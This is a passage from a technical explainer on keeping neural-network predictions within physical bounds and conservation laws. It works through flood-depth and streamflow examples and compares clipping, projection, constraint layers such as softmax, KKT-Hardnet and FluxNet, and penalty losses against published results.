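Logarithms also change how much each error adds to the training loss. Predicting 0.01 m instead of 0.02 m adds as much as predicting 1 m instead of 2 m, although the second error matters far more in a flood.

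Zeros are also a problem, because ln 0 is undefined. A common solution is to add a small constant c and train on ln(y + c). The network's output z is then converted back with e^z − c, which can be as low as −c, so with c = 0.01 m the network can again predict a depth of −0.01 m. A smaller constant also makes errors near zero count for much more in training, because the distance between dry ground and 0.10 m of water on the logarithmic scale is 2.4 with c = 0.01 m but 4.6 with c = 0.001 m.

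### Distributions that respect the bound

A network can also output the parameters of a probability distribution instead of a single value. The training loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the distribution assigns to the true value. If the distribution covers only the physically possible range, its averages, intervals and random samples also stay within that range.

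| Distribution | Parameters | Probability of exactly zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Shape k, scale θ | 0 | kθ |
| Lognormal | m, s | 0 | e^(m + s²/2) |
| Normal censored at zero | μ, σ | Φ(−μ/σ) | μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ) |
| Zero/non-zero step, then gamma | Chance of water p, then k and θ | 1 − p | pkθ |

Gamma and lognormal distributions suit quantities that are always positive, such as the flow of a river that never dries up. They assign no probability to a value of exactly zero, so they cannot describe a flood map in which most cells are dry.

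A censored normal distribution starts with an ordinary normal distribution and moves everything below zero to exactly zero. With μ = −0.10 m and σ = 0.10 m, a cell has an 84% chance of being dry and an average depth of 0.008 m. The loss for one cell is

−ln Φ(−μ/σ) if the cell is dry,

−ln [φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ] if the depth y is above zero.

This avoids the main weakness of a ReLU, which gives no correction when its input z is negative. Suppose μ is −0.20 m in a cell that is 0.30 m deep. The true depth is five standard deviations above μ, so the loss is large and its gradient pulls μ upwards.

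Censoring also works at an upper limit. If a network predicts μ = 56 MW and σ = 4 MW for the 54 MW Norwegian wind farm, clipping the 95% interval would leave 48 to 54 MW. A censored distribution also gives a 69% probability of full power.

The method in the last row of the table uses one output for the chance that a cell is wet and others for the depth if it is. If the chance is 20% and the average depth when wet is 0.30 m, the overall average is 0.06 m. That average is right for adding up volumes, but the cell is most likely dry and, if it floods, the water will probably be much deeper than 0.06 m. An engineer mapping flooded areas can use the 20% directly. Moldovan and colleagues suggest a similar separate output for "no rain" as future work.

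The parameters also need bounds, since a standard deviation or a gamma scale must be positive and a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Softplus or the exponential works for the positive parameters and the sigmoid for probabilities, because these parameters rarely need to be exactly at a limit.

### Options in NeuralHydrology

NeuralHydrology, a software package for predicting streamflow with neural networks, lets users choose a linear, ReLU or softplus output activation for a network that predicts a single value, according to its *Configuration Arguments*. Linear is the default, so the predicted flow can be negative unless the user changes the setting.

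By default, the package subtracts the mean from each variable and divides by the standard deviation. If a user selects ReLU without changing this, the predicted flow can never drop below its mean, because the mean becomes zero on the standardised scale and ReLU cannot output negative values. A separate setting turns off the subtraction.

NeuralHydrology can also predict distributions. Its *Modelzoo* describes one option that mixes normal distributions and two that mix asymmetric Laplace distributions, which have a sharp peak and can be steeper on one side. The normal mixture uses an exponential to keep its variances positive, but the distributions still extend below zero, so some sampled flows can be negative.

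In NeuralHydrology, the user can leave negative samples alone, clip them (set them to zero) or truncate them (draw them again). For a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1 m³/s, about 16% of samples are negative. Clipping turns these into zeros and raises the average to 1.08 m³/s, while truncating leaves no zeros but raises it to 1.29 m³/s. Clipping therefore suits a stream that sometimes runs dry. Truncating gives more realistic samples for a river that always flows, but it raises the average flow more.

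Truncating also limits the number of redraws. If 30% of samples are negative and the limit is five redraws, about 0.07% are still negative after the last one. Both options act only when the program draws samples, so they do not train the network to avoid negative flows.

Another setting clips negative predictions to zero only while the package calculates accuracy scores. The saved files always contain the raw outputs, so anyone reproducing the scores from them has to clip the predictions first.

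### When a correct bound lowers accuracy

Enforcing a physically correct bound can make a model less accurate. Khanna, Kanungo and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Local Condition Violations on Energy Computations in DFT*, illustrate this with three small invented datasets in which y is never negative. They fitted a straight line to each dataset twice, once without constraints and once requiring the line to stay at or above zero. The constraint lowered the mean absolute error in the first dataset, left it unchanged in the second and raised it slightly in the third.

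The example came from a puzzle in quantum chemistry. Khanna and colleagues were studying approximate formulas for molecular energy, and these formulas should satisfy certain exact conditions. One formula tended to have smaller errors in total energy for molecules where it violated a condition more strongly. This is only a correlation, but the straight lines show that such a result can arise without anything specific to chemistry.

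The three flooded cells show how a correct bound can make some predictions worse. Without the bound, the best-fitting line predicts −0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 m. If the line must stay at or above zero from the first cell to the third, the best fit becomes 0, 0.12 and 0.24 m. Raising the left end to zero makes the line less steep, which worsens the predictions for the other two cells. The root-mean-square error rises from 0.071 to 0.077 m, but the mean absolute error falls from 0.067 to 0.060 m, so whether the bound improves the fit depends on the error measure.

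Requiring a fitted line to be non-negative cannot reduce the squared error on the data used for fitting, because the unconstrained line already has the lowest squared error of any line. Clipping the unconstrained line, which sets negative predictions to zero, does reduce the error, because it changes only the impossible value and moves it closer to the measured one. Training with a ReLU on the output removes the error entirely, because the line fed into the ReLU can still go below zero.

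## How can several outputs stay non-negative and still add up?

Three equal cells of a flood map hold a known volume of water, so their depths must add up to 0.6 m. A network predicts depths of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 m. The total is right, but the third depth is impossible. Replacing negative outputs with zero fixes that depth but raises the total to 0.7 m. The simplest way to correct the total is to subtract the extra 0.1 m equally from the three cells, which makes the third depth negative again.

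| Method | Depths | Sum | Squared distance from the raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 0.50, 0.20, −0.10 m | 0.60 m | 0 |
| Clipping | 0.50, 0.20, 0 m | 0.70 m | 0.0100 m² |
| Clipping, then subtracting the excess equally | 0.47, 0.17, −0.03 m | 0.60 m | 0.0067 m² |
| Clipping, then rescaling | 0.43, 0.17, 0 m | 0.60 m | 0.0159 m² |
| Projection | 0.45, 0.15, 0 m | 0.60 m | 0.0150 m² |

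Clipping raises the total from 0.6 m to 0.7 m. Subtracting a third of the excess from each cell restores the total but lowers the third cell from zero to −0.03 m. Rescaling multiplies every clipped depth by 0.6/0.7, which restores the total without making any depth negative, but it removes most of the excess from the deepest cell.

Projection moves the prediction to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints. Here it minimises

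½ Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² subject to Σ yᵢ = 0.6 and yᵢ ≥ 0,

where ŷᵢ is the raw output for cell i and yᵢ the corrected depth. In every cell that stays wet, the minimum requires yᵢ − ŷᵢ + τ = 0, with the same number τ for all of them. The other cells sit at zero, so

yᵢ = max(0, ŷᵢ − τ).

If two cells stay wet, then (0.5 − τ) + (0.2 − τ) = 0.6, so τ = 0.05. Subtracting τ from the third cell's output would give −0.15 m, so that cell is set to zero, which confirms that only two cells stay wet. For a large map, a program sorts the raw outputs and tries the deepest cell alone, then the deepest two, and so on, stopping when the next cell would have a negative depth.

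If the true depths satisfy the constraints, this projection reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance it moves the prediction, here 0.015 m². Rescaling can increase the error. Suppose the true depths are 0.6, 0 and 0 m and the raw outputs are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 m. Rescaling gives 0.45, 0.075 and 0.075 m, which raises the total squared error from 0.020 to 0.034 m². Projection gives 0.53, 0.03 and 0.03 m and lowers it to 0.007 m², but it makes the prediction for the deepest cell worse, because the raw output there was exactly right. Projection therefore guarantees an improvement only in the total squared error, whereas clipping improves every value it changes.

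When cells differ in area, the balance becomes Σ aᵢyᵢ = V, where aᵢ is the area of cell i and V is the volume. The same derivation then gives yᵢ = max(0, ŷᵢ − τaᵢ), so a 25-hectare cell would lose 25 times as much depth as a one-hectare cell. Multiplying each squared change by the cell's area before minimising lowers all wet cells by the same depth instead.

### Layers that restore a known total

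A network can apply such a correction in its last layer, so that it trains with the balance in place. Harder, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling*, compared several of these layers. Downscaling turns a coarse weather map into a fine one. Each coarse pixel has a value x, and the n fine pixels inside it must average x. With z₁ to zₙ as the network's outputs before the layer, the three simplest versions are

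additive: yⱼ = zⱼ + x − mean(z),

multiplicative: yⱼ = zⱼ · x / mean(z),

softmax: yⱼ = exp(zⱼ) · x / mean(exp(z)).

The additive, multiplicative and softmax layers all give the right average by construction, but only the softmax layer also rules out negative values. If the required average is 0.2 m, outputs of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 already meet it, so the additive and multiplicative layers leave them unchanged, including the negative one. The multiplicative layer can also become unstable when the outputs add up to nearly zero. Outputs of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.69 add up to only 0.01, so the layer multiplies them by 60 to reach the required total of 0.6, which gives depths of 30, 12 and −41.4 m.

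The softmax layer turns 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 into 0.26, 0.19 and 0.14 m. It is a poor way to correct depths that have already been predicted, because it treats its inputs as logarithms. A network trained with the layer learns to produce inputs on that scale. The layer can never make a cell completely dry while the total is positive, but it can come close. For example, if one cell has 0.45 m of water, a cell whose input is 6.1 lower has 1 mm.

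Harder and colleagues tested the layers on the total water in the air column above each point. They averaged 4 × 4 pixel blocks to make the coarse maps, trained on 40,000 examples and tested on 10,000. In one comparison, the root-mean-square error was 0.661 for the unconstrained network, 0.657 with clipping and 0.582 with the softmax layer.

The gain from clipping is probably not real. Another table in the same study gives 0.657 for the unconstrained network without clipping. Negative pixels were also far too rare to matter. The study reports them "per mil.", which must mean per million, because some entries exceed 1,000. The unconstrained network produced 2.41 per million, or about one per 25 maps. Clipping so few pixels could lower the error from 0.661 to 0.657 only if a typical negative pixel were wrong by about 47 units, more than 70 times the average error.

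The table below adds a second task, in which a different network refines three successive maps at once.

| Last layer | Error, single maps | Negative pixels per million | Error, three successive maps | Negative pixels per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 2.41 | 0.672 | 55 |
| Additive | 0.580 | 1.42 | 0.499 | 1,358 |
| Multiplicative | 0.606 | 0 | 0.903 | 0.25 |
| Softmax | 0.582 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

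The additive layer was as accurate as the softmax layer in both tasks, so the improvement came from enforcing the balance rather than from ruling out negative values. But on the successive maps, the additive layer produced about 25 times as many negative pixels as using no layer, because it lowers every pixel in a block by the same amount, however little water the pixel holds. The equal subtraction in the three cells had the same problem. Clipping afterwards would remove the negative values but break the balance again.

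### Completion

Completion takes a shorter route to a balance: the network predicts all the outputs but one, and the program computes the last from the others. If the network predicts 0.5 and 0.2 m for two of the three cells, the third must be

0.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.1 m.

The balance holds exactly, but the completed value can be negative. It also accumulates the errors of all the other values. If the errors in n − 1 equal cells are independent with standard deviation σ, the error in the completed cell has standard deviation σ√(n − 1). On a map with 659 equal cells and σ = 0.01 m, that is 0.26 m. Completion therefore works better when the remainder goes to a large, deep body of water such as a reservoir, where the same volume changes the depth very little.

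Yu and colleagues measured this effect on limits in their vehicle forecasts. Their method, the Markovian Dynamics Enforcer (MaDE), corrects a finished forecast one time step at a time:

1. A network infers the steering angle and acceleration that would take the vehicle from its last state to the predicted one.
2. A model of vehicle motion computes the next position, heading and speed from those controls. This is the completion step.
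3. If the result breaks a limit, the program changes the controls in small steps to reduce the violation, and recomputes the vehicle's state after each change. It stops after at most 50 steps.

| Forecast | Violation rate, all test windows | Violation rate, moving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 13.8% | 5.0% |
| Completion only | 32.1% | 11.8% |
| Completion and correction | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Completion alone more than doubled the violation rate. It makes successive states agree with the model of motion, even when that requires a steering angle beyond the limit. A classical smoothing method that used the same kind of vehicle model but no limits also raised the rate, from 5.7% to 8.6% for one of the three network designs.

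The full correction lowered the violation rate but multiplied the average position error by 1.57 to 1.83. The corrected paths fitted a simple vehicle model more closely than the recorded paths of real vehicles did, so part of the extra error may arise because the model is too simple for real driving. In a simulation where the simple model was exactly right, Yu and colleagues deliberately pushed vehicle states outside their limits. MaDE brought them back to an average of 3.7 units from the true path, compared with 13.4 for clipping.

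### Projection onto general constraints

For balances that are linear in the outputs, projection needs no search. Write the balances as By = b, where each row of the matrix B holds the coefficients of one balance. The nearest point that satisfies them is

y = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − b).

For three cells with a fixed total, B is the row (1, 1, 1), BBᵀ is 3, and the formula subtracts a third of the excess from each cell. The coefficients can be unequal in chemistry, where reactions conserve atoms but molecules contain different numbers of them. For example, nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) and the nitrate radical (NO₃) combine to form N₂O₅, which has two nitrogen atoms. Suppose a network predicts changes of −1.0, −1.0 and +0.7 in the amounts of the three gases. Total nitrogen then changes by −1.0 − 1.0 + 2 × 0.7 = −0.6, when it should not change. With B = (1, 1, 2), the formula corrects the changes to −0.9,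 −0.9 and +0.9. Oxygen also balances in this case. But the formula does not enforce bounds, so if the air held only 0.5 units of NO₂, a change of −0.9 would leave a negative amount.

Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, describe KKT-Hardnet, a layer that handles bounds and nonlinear equations together. It starts from the conditions that hold at the nearest valid point, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions:

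1. The difference between the corrected and the raw output is a combination of the constraints' gradients, each with its own multiplier. The number τ in the three-cell example is such a multiplier.
2. Every equation holds.
3. Every limit g ≤ 0 becomes g + s = 0, where the slack s is the distance left before the limit.
4. For each limit, the multiplier ν and the slack s are both non-negative, and at least one of them is zero. A wet cell has slack and needs no push from its bound, while a cell held at zero has no slack.

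The layer replaces condition 4 with the single equation ν + s − √(ν² + s²) = 0, which is true only when condition 4 is. All the conditions are now equations, so Newton's method can solve them together. It replaces each equation with a straight-line approximation, solves those, and repeats from the new point. If it converges, the constraints hold to a chosen tolerance, typically one part in a million. For curved constraints, it may find a valid point that is not the nearest one.

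The amount of computation depends on the number of outputs and limits. A map of 659 depths with one balance and 659 bounds would have 1,978 unknowns: the depths, one multiplier for the balance, and a multiplier and a slack for each bound. With up to 30 Newton steps in each of 216 passes, a rollout could require solving that system 6,480 times. Sorting the depths solves the same problem with far less computation, so the general method is worth using only for constraints without such a shortcut.

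Iftakher and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated distillation column that separates a refrigerant, and on a plant that blends feeds with different sulphur contents. The errors below are mean squared errors on validation data and can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Error without projection | Error with projection | Mean violation without | Mean violation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
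| Distillation, four linear balances | 0.00019 | 0.00015 | 0.0069 | 0.00000009 |
| Distillation, six balances, some nonlinear | 0.00000004 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.00000002 |
| Blending, equations and sulphur limits | 67.8 | 92.3 | 551 | 0.00001 |

The projection improved accuracy by 23% with four linear balances, but increased the error by a factor of almost three million with all six constraints. If the data satisfy the constraints, a true projection cannot increase the error of a given set of raw outputs that much, because it moves them no further than their distance from the true values. The error can therefore at most double, and the squared error can at most quadruple. Either the data did not satisfy the equations, or the training or the solver went badly wrong. Iftakher and colleagues suggest that the data were the cause, noting that an unconstrained network fits its examples even where those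 examples violate the physics.

HardNet++, a layer that Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, introduced, also works through straight-line approximations, but it solves for the outputs alone. Each step is

y_new = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r,

where r lists the current violations, J holds the slopes of the constraints at y, I is the identity matrix and ε is a damping number that keeps the steps short. For an excess of 0.1 m in three cells and ε = 0.3, looking at the balance alone, one step removes 91% of the excess and the next removes 91% of the rest. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violations shrink towards zero at a steady rate if the constraints are smooth enough, the slopes of the violated ones stay independent, and ε is large enough. The proof does not promise zero after any finite number of steps.

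HardNet++ was tested on a problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints, in which a wheeled robot has to plan ten moves around an obstacle. After 500 steps, its average violation of the equations of motion was 0.0013, and the largest was 0.058. DC3, the older completion-and-correction method that inspired MaDE, satisfied those equations exactly, but its largest violation of the obstacle limit was 0.066, compared with 0.006 for HardNet++. The objective value of DC3's plans was also 14% above the minimum, compared with 1.4% for HardNet++.

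Oh, Min and colleagues (2026), in *SOC-Net*, give up generality for a stronger guarantee. Their layer handles second-order cone constraints, which limit the length of a vector by a linear expression. A speed limit on floodwater has this form. If water has depth d and momentum (m₁, m₂), and no flow can exceed 5 m/s, then

√(m₁² + m₂²) ≤ 5d.

Suppose the raw output is a depth d of 0.02 m and a momentum of (0.3, 0.4) m²/s, which implies a speed of 25 m/s. The length of the momentum vector is 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 5d = 0.1. SOC-Net sets both to their average, 0.3, which gives a depth of 0.06 m, a momentum of (0.18, 0.24) m²/s and a speed of 5 m/s. The corrected depth can never be negative, because 5d is always at least the length of the momentum vector, and a length is never negative. But the correction adds 0.04 m of water, so it would not preserve a fixed total.

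SOC-Net cannot add that total as a further constraint, because each constraint must be able to take any of its reachable values regardless of the others. Three depths and their sum don't meet this condition, because the depths determine the sum. When the condition is met, SOC-Net only has to evaluate a formula or solve one equation in one unknown for each constraint. In tests on contact forces with friction and on obstacle avoidance, it satisfied every constraint at every input and ran faster than the solvers and iterative layers that Oh and colleagues compared it with.

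The layers differ most when time runs out, as it can in a controller that must answer within milliseconds.

| Layer | Constraints | Guarantee | Work per prediction | If the solver stops early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Non-negative outputs with a known total | Both, apart from rounding | One exponential per output | No solver |
| Closed-form projection | Linear balances | The balances but not the bounds | One small linear system | No solver |
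| KKT-Hardnet | Nonlinear equations and limits | All, to a tolerance, if Newton's method converges | Up to 30 or 100 systems in the tests | Violations can remain |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear equations and limits | Violations shrink towards zero under stated conditions | 500 systems in the test | Violations remain |
| SOC-Net | Independent cone constraints | All, for every input | A formula or one equation per constraint | Constraints hold, but the correction is less accurate |
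| MaDE | A model of motion and limits | Agreement with its own model | Up to 50 corrections per time step | Agreement holds, but limits may not |

In about 1% of corrections, MaDE reached its cap of 50 with a limit still broken. SOC-Net avoids broken limits by converting any approximate solution into a point on the boundary of the allowed region.

### Projecting during training or only afterwards

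An engineer can train an ordinary network and project its predictions afterwards, or include the projection in training. Goertzen and colleagues argue for including it, because training then minimises the error of the projected prediction, which is the one people will use. A network trained without the projection may produce raw outputs that are good by themselves but poor once projected. Neither they nor Iftakher and colleagues trained the same network both ways, so their results do not measure the benefit of including the projection in training.

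Projection can also block training. In the three-cell example, the layer passes back only the differences between the errors of the wet cells, because τ cancels any change they share. It passes back nothing from a cell at zero. If the true depths are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 m, the projected depths of 0.45, 0.15 and 0 m have errors of +0.05, +0.05 and −0.10 m. The two wet cells have the same error and the third cell is at zero, so the gradient is zero. The network learns nothing from this example, although it predicts dry ground where there is 0.1 m of water. The raw outputs would have given a useful gradient, largest for the third cell.

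Iftakher and colleagues partly address this by training the network without the layer until its error is small, then switching the layer on. They meant this to give Newton's method a better starting point, but it also means that cells the network wrongly predicts to be dry can rise above zero before the layer is applied. In the blending task, they switched the layer on around the 25th pass through the data, and the error jumped and then fell again.

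### Moving water instead of correcting depths

FluxNet, the design of Lan and colleagues, avoids the conflict by predicting how much water moves from each cell to its neighbours. The new depth is

new depth = old depth − outflow to neighbours + inflow from neighbours.

Every amount that leaves one cell enters another, so the total cannot change, whatever the network predicts. To keep depths non-negative, no cell may send out more than it holds. For a cell i with depth dᵢ, the amount sent to neighbour j is

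Fᵢⱼ = dᵢ · αᵢ · πᵢⱼ.

Here αᵢ is the share of the cell's water that flows out, and a sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1. The πᵢⱼ are the fractions of that outflow that go to each neighbour, and a softmax makes them add up to 1. The total outflow is αᵢdᵢ, which is never more than dᵢ, and inflow can only add water.

Suppose three cells in a row hold 0.40, 0.20 and 0 m of water. The first loses a quarter of its water, 0.10 m, all to the second. The second loses half of its water, also 0.10 m, of which 0.04 m goes to the first and 0.06 m to the third. The third is empty, so it loses none. The new depths are 0.34, 0.20 and 0.06 m, which still add up to 0.60 m.

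A sigmoid or softmax never returns exactly zero or one, so under this formula a wet cell always sends at least a trace of water to every neighbour, even uphill, and can never empty completely in one step. A dry cell stays exactly dry if all its neighbours are dry. In each step, water can move only within the chosen neighbourhood, which extended one cell in every direction in the shallow-water test.

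Momentum can be negative, so it has to be handled separately. Lan and colleagues' model moves momentum with the water and adds a pressure term proportional to the square of the depth, which becomes small where the water is shallow. They trained it on 50 simulations on a 64 × 64 grid, in which 5 to 35% of the cells began dry, and tested it on 50 others. In the table, "clip and restore" means setting negative depths to zero and restoring the total volume after each step.

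| Network | Mean depth error (thousandths) | Drift in total volume | Negative depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 72.8 | 0.051 | 3.15% |
| ResNet with a penalty for drift | 24.9 | 0.0019 | 1.24% |
| ResNet, clip and restore | 9.41 | 0.0000003 | 0 |
| FluxNet on a ResNet | 1.75 | 0.00000003 | 0 |
| FNO | 5.93 | 0.010 | 0.80% |
| FNO with a penalty for drift | 11.6 | 0.0020 | 1.00% |
| FNO, clip and restore | 5.47 | 0.0000003 | 0 |
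| FluxNet on an FNO | 1.37 | 0.000003 | 0 |

FluxNet's depth error was 81% lower than clip and restore's with the ResNet and 75% lower with the FNO, although both methods kept depths valid and the total almost constant. Lan and colleagues attribute large drifts in total momentum to the clip-and-restore correction, but momentum drifted about as much without it, so the correction more likely failed to remove the drift than caused it.

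Tests with parts of the design removed show the separate effects of the bound and the balance. A version that moved water between cells without limiting the outflow kept the total volume almost exactly but still predicted negative depths at 3.13% of points. Its mean depth error was 117 thousandths, worse than the plain ResNet, though this figure varied widely between trained networks. Limiting the outflow cut the error to 3.89 thousandths, and the special treatment of momentum reduced it further to 1.75. In the downscaling experiment, by contrast, almost all of the improvement came from the balance. This difference makes sense because the air column is almost never completely dry, while dry ground is common across a flood map, and in a rollout each negative depth is fed into the next prediction.

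An upper limit alone can be enforced the same way, by capping inflow instead of outflow. For two limits at once, as with traffic density between 0 and 1, FluxNet makes two sets of predictions, one that respects each limit, and averages them. The average can still break a limit. If a stretch of road has a density of 0.90, and the lower-limit set adds 0.30 while the upper-limit set adds 0.08, the average adds 0.19 and raises the density to 1.09. Training penalises differences between the two sets, but FluxNet on a ResNet still broke the lower limit at 0.59% of points and the upper limit at 0.01%. On an FNO the rates were 2.47% and 1.02%, higher than the plain FNO's 1.36% and 0.50%, although the violations were about half as large and the forecasts more than twice as accurate. A ResNet with a sigmoid output broke neither limit, but its average error was 0.083, ten times that of the plain ResNet,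 and its total drifted more.

In a real flood, water also enters and leaves the mapped area. Lan and colleagues tested open boundaries only on a one-dimensional road, and none of their tests included a source such as rain. They suggest handling sources in a separate step. For a flood map, that step would need its own limit, because a cell cannot lose more water to the soil or drains than it holds.

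### When the total itself is wrong

When a network is forced to satisfy a balance exactly, any error in the total carries over into its predictions. Iftakher and colleagues give an extreme example, apparently unintentionally. They train a network to learn y = x² for x between 1 and 2 while requiring y ≤ x, which every example above x = 1 violates. The constraint layer enforces this rule almost perfectly, but the squared error on validation data rises from 0.028 to 0.99, about what a network would get by predicting y = x everywhere.

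A smaller mismatch between the coarse and fine data can be harmless. Harder and colleagues also downscaled temperature forecasts for the area around Lake George in New York, using coarse and fine maps from separate runs of a weather model. The averages of the fine maps differed from the coarse values by about 0.68, but the softmax layer still lowered the mean absolute error from 0.618 to 0.592. Harder and colleagues suggest that this small mismatch looked like random noise, which adds no consistent bias. With a Norwegian climate model, the mismatch was 2.48, and the network without a constraint layer was the most accurate.

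Streamflow forecasting meets this problem with rainfall records. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a series of weather data day by day and keeps an internal memory of what came before. In a mass-conserving LSTM, the memory consists of stores of water. On each day,

water available = redistributed old storage + rain,

outflow = o × water available,

new storage = (1 − o) × water available,

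where the network sets a share o between 0 and 1 for each store. With stores of 30 and 10 mm, 10 mm of rain split evenly between them, and shares of 0.2 and 0.4, the outflow is 7 + 6 = 13 mm and 37 mm remains. The outflow can be neither negative nor more than the water available, by the same reasoning as in FluxNet. To allow for evaporation, the network can send part of the outflow to the air instead of the river.

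The mass balance should help most in a storm larger than any in the training data. More rain adds more water to the network's stores, so the predicted flow can keep rising, whereas an ordinary LSTM's prediction has an upper limit however much rain falls. But the balance depends on accurate rain measurements. If the gauges in a mountain catchment miss much of the snow and record 500 mm a year while the river carries 550 mm, a mass-conserving LSTM must, over many years, predict at least 50 mm a year too little. An ordinary LSTM can learn that the gauges read low there. If the gauges read too high, the mass-conserving LSTM can still match the river by counting the surplus as evaporation, but its evaporation estimate will then be wrong.

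In a dry catchment, the water balance constrains river flow only loosely. If 600 mm of rain falls in a year and 60 mm reaches the river, the rule that outflow cannot exceed rainfall allows a forecast ten times too high. The constraint would be tight only if evaporation were also measured.

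## How far do penalty terms and physics-informed losses go?

A soft constraint adds a penalty term to the training loss, so training settles on a compromise between the rule and the data. If the rule specifies a wrong total, the error does less harm than under a hard constraint, but the predictions are not guaranteed to satisfy the rule.

For negative depths, a common version is

L = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ (1/N) Σ max(0, −ŷᵢ)²,

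where the penalty weight λ is a number that the engineer chooses. Leaving out the factor 1/N, the loss for one cell changes with its prediction at the rate

2(ŷ − y) if ŷ is zero or more,

2(ŷ − y) + 2λŷ if ŷ is negative.

If the network predicts −0.03 m for a dry cell, the gradient of the loss is −0.06 without the penalty and −0.66 with λ = 10. On dry ground, the penalty makes a negative prediction count 1 + λ times as much in the loss as a positive prediction of the same size.

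The penalty's effect on the model's weights fades as the violation shrinks, while errors in other cells continue to affect the same weights. Training stops where the two effects cancel, which can leave a prediction slightly below zero. In the earlier example of three cells with true depths of 0, 0 and 0.30 m, the straight line that minimizes the loss predicts −0.30/(6 + 5λ) metres for the first cell, which is negative however large λ is.

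| Penalty weight λ | Predicted depths | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050, 0.100, 0.250 m | 0.071 m |
| 1 | −0.027, 0.109, 0.245 m | 0.072 m |
| 10 | −0.005, 0.118, 0.241 m | 0.076 m |
| 100 | −0.0006, 0.120, 0.240 m | 0.077 m |

No finite penalty weight λ brings the first depth to zero. The violations become tiny as λ grows, but one cell in three is still in violation in every row.

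A penalty proportional to the violation, λ max(0, −ŷ), has a gradient of the same size at any distance below zero. In this example, a weight of 0.12 m or more keeps the prediction for the first cell at exactly zero. But neither penalty applies to inputs not used in training. One cell further onto dry ground, the line for λ = 100 predicts −0.12 m.

### Penalties where nobody has measured

A program can calculate the penalty on negative depths without knowing the true depth, so it can apply the penalty to any input, including storms that nobody has measured or simulated. This is the main advantage of penalties over ordinary training examples.

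In the three-cell example, an engineer could add a heavy penalty for negative depth at the fourth cell, where the line gave −0.12 m, without knowing the actual depth there. The best line then gives almost zero in that cell and 0.06, 0.13 and 0.19 m in the other three. This removes the violation but raises the error in the three measured cells from 0.077 to 0.10 m. A neural network can fit a curve, so it would usually lose less accuracy, but it could still predict negative depths between or beyond the inputs where the penalty is applied.

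### The aerosol experiment

Harder and colleagues compared penalties with corrections on the aerosol surrogate whose raw predictions were negative 13.4% of the time. If xᵢ is a current value and yᵢ is the predicted change, the positivity penalty is

Σ βᵢ max(0, −(xᵢ + yᵢ))²,

and the mass penalty is

Σ αₛ |sum of the predicted mass changes for substance s|.

The mass changes should add up to zero for each substance because the modelled processes only move it between kinds of particle. The researchers tuned the weights α and β by hand.

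They also tried two remedies after training, correction, which sets negative totals to zero, and completion, which computes one of each substance's changes from its other changes. The training data came from days in January and April and the test data from October. Each row is an average over five trained networks. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain.

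| Version | Negative predictions | Average violation over all predictions | Mass violation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 13.4% | 0.00151 | 0.00037 | 0.763 |
| Positivity penalty | 8.9% | 0.00008 | 0.0024 | 0.709 |
| Mass penalty | 14.4% | 0.00169 | 0.00014 | 0.730 |
| Correction | 0 | 0 | 0.0011 | 0.771 |
| Completion | 14.6% | 0.00170 | 0 | 0.738 |

The positivity penalty removed only a third of the negative predictions but made the remaining ones about 92% smaller in magnitude on average, the same pattern as in the three cells. It also lowered R² and made the mass violation more than six times as large. Correction did better than the penalty in every column. It removed all the negative values and slightly improved accuracy. It still roughly tripled the mass violation, because raising negative values to zero adds mass.

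Completion removed the mass violation and the mass penalty cut it by about 60%, but both left slightly more negative values than the base network. Harder and colleagues left combining both constraints to future work. They also found that using correction and completion during training did not improve the results.

If the mass penalty's weight is too large, training can produce a network that predicts no change, which conserves mass perfectly but is useless as a forecast.

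### Penalties on flood maps

D'Costa and colleagues penalised predictions in which water runs uphill or appears from nowhere. Their network forecasts water depths in Norfolk, Virginia, for the next hour. Its last layer has a ReLU, which prevents negative depths, so the penalties do not have to. The gravity penalty applies where the predicted depth increases more strongly towards higher water levels. The continuity penalty averages the change in depth over blocks of 5 × 5 cells and applies where water increases by more than the rain allows. It also penalises excessive losses of water, but only a tenth as much, because water can soak into the ground.

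Early in training, the predictions are almost random and the penalties could outweigh the error on the data. The researchers therefore raised the penalty weights gradually over the first 15 passes through the data.

| Network | Mean absolute error | Share of cells predicted wet (true share 9.3%) | Flooded street cells found | Predicted street flooding that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 0.009 m | 8.5% | 54% | 58% |
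| Gravity and continuity, wet cells weighted 10 times | 0.016 m | 29.6% | 85% | 26% |
| Gravity and continuity, wet cells weighted 100 times | 0.034 m | 69.0% | 98% | 13% |

A prediction can have a near-zero physical penalty and still be badly wrong. The gravity penalty fell to about one millionth in both penalised networks, including the one that predicted water on 69% of the map.

D'Costa and colleagues credit the gravity penalty for the better detection of flooded streets. Based on the table, the tenfold weight on wet cells may also be a cause, since it too makes a network predict more water. They did not train a network with that weight alone, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. They also do not report the gravity penalty's value for the network trained without it, so the size of any improvement in that value is unknown.

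Another test added a penalty for predicting water in dry cells. When the penalty applied equally to all dry cells, the network found only 17% of the flooded street cells. Weakening it by up to 85% in low-lying channels raised this share to 39% and lowered the mean error from 0.017 to 0.013 m.

The type of balance matters too. *DUALFloodGNN* compares networks with a penalty for the whole catchment, a penalty for each node, both or neither.

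| Balance penalty | Error in water volume per node | Error in flow per link |
|---|---|---|
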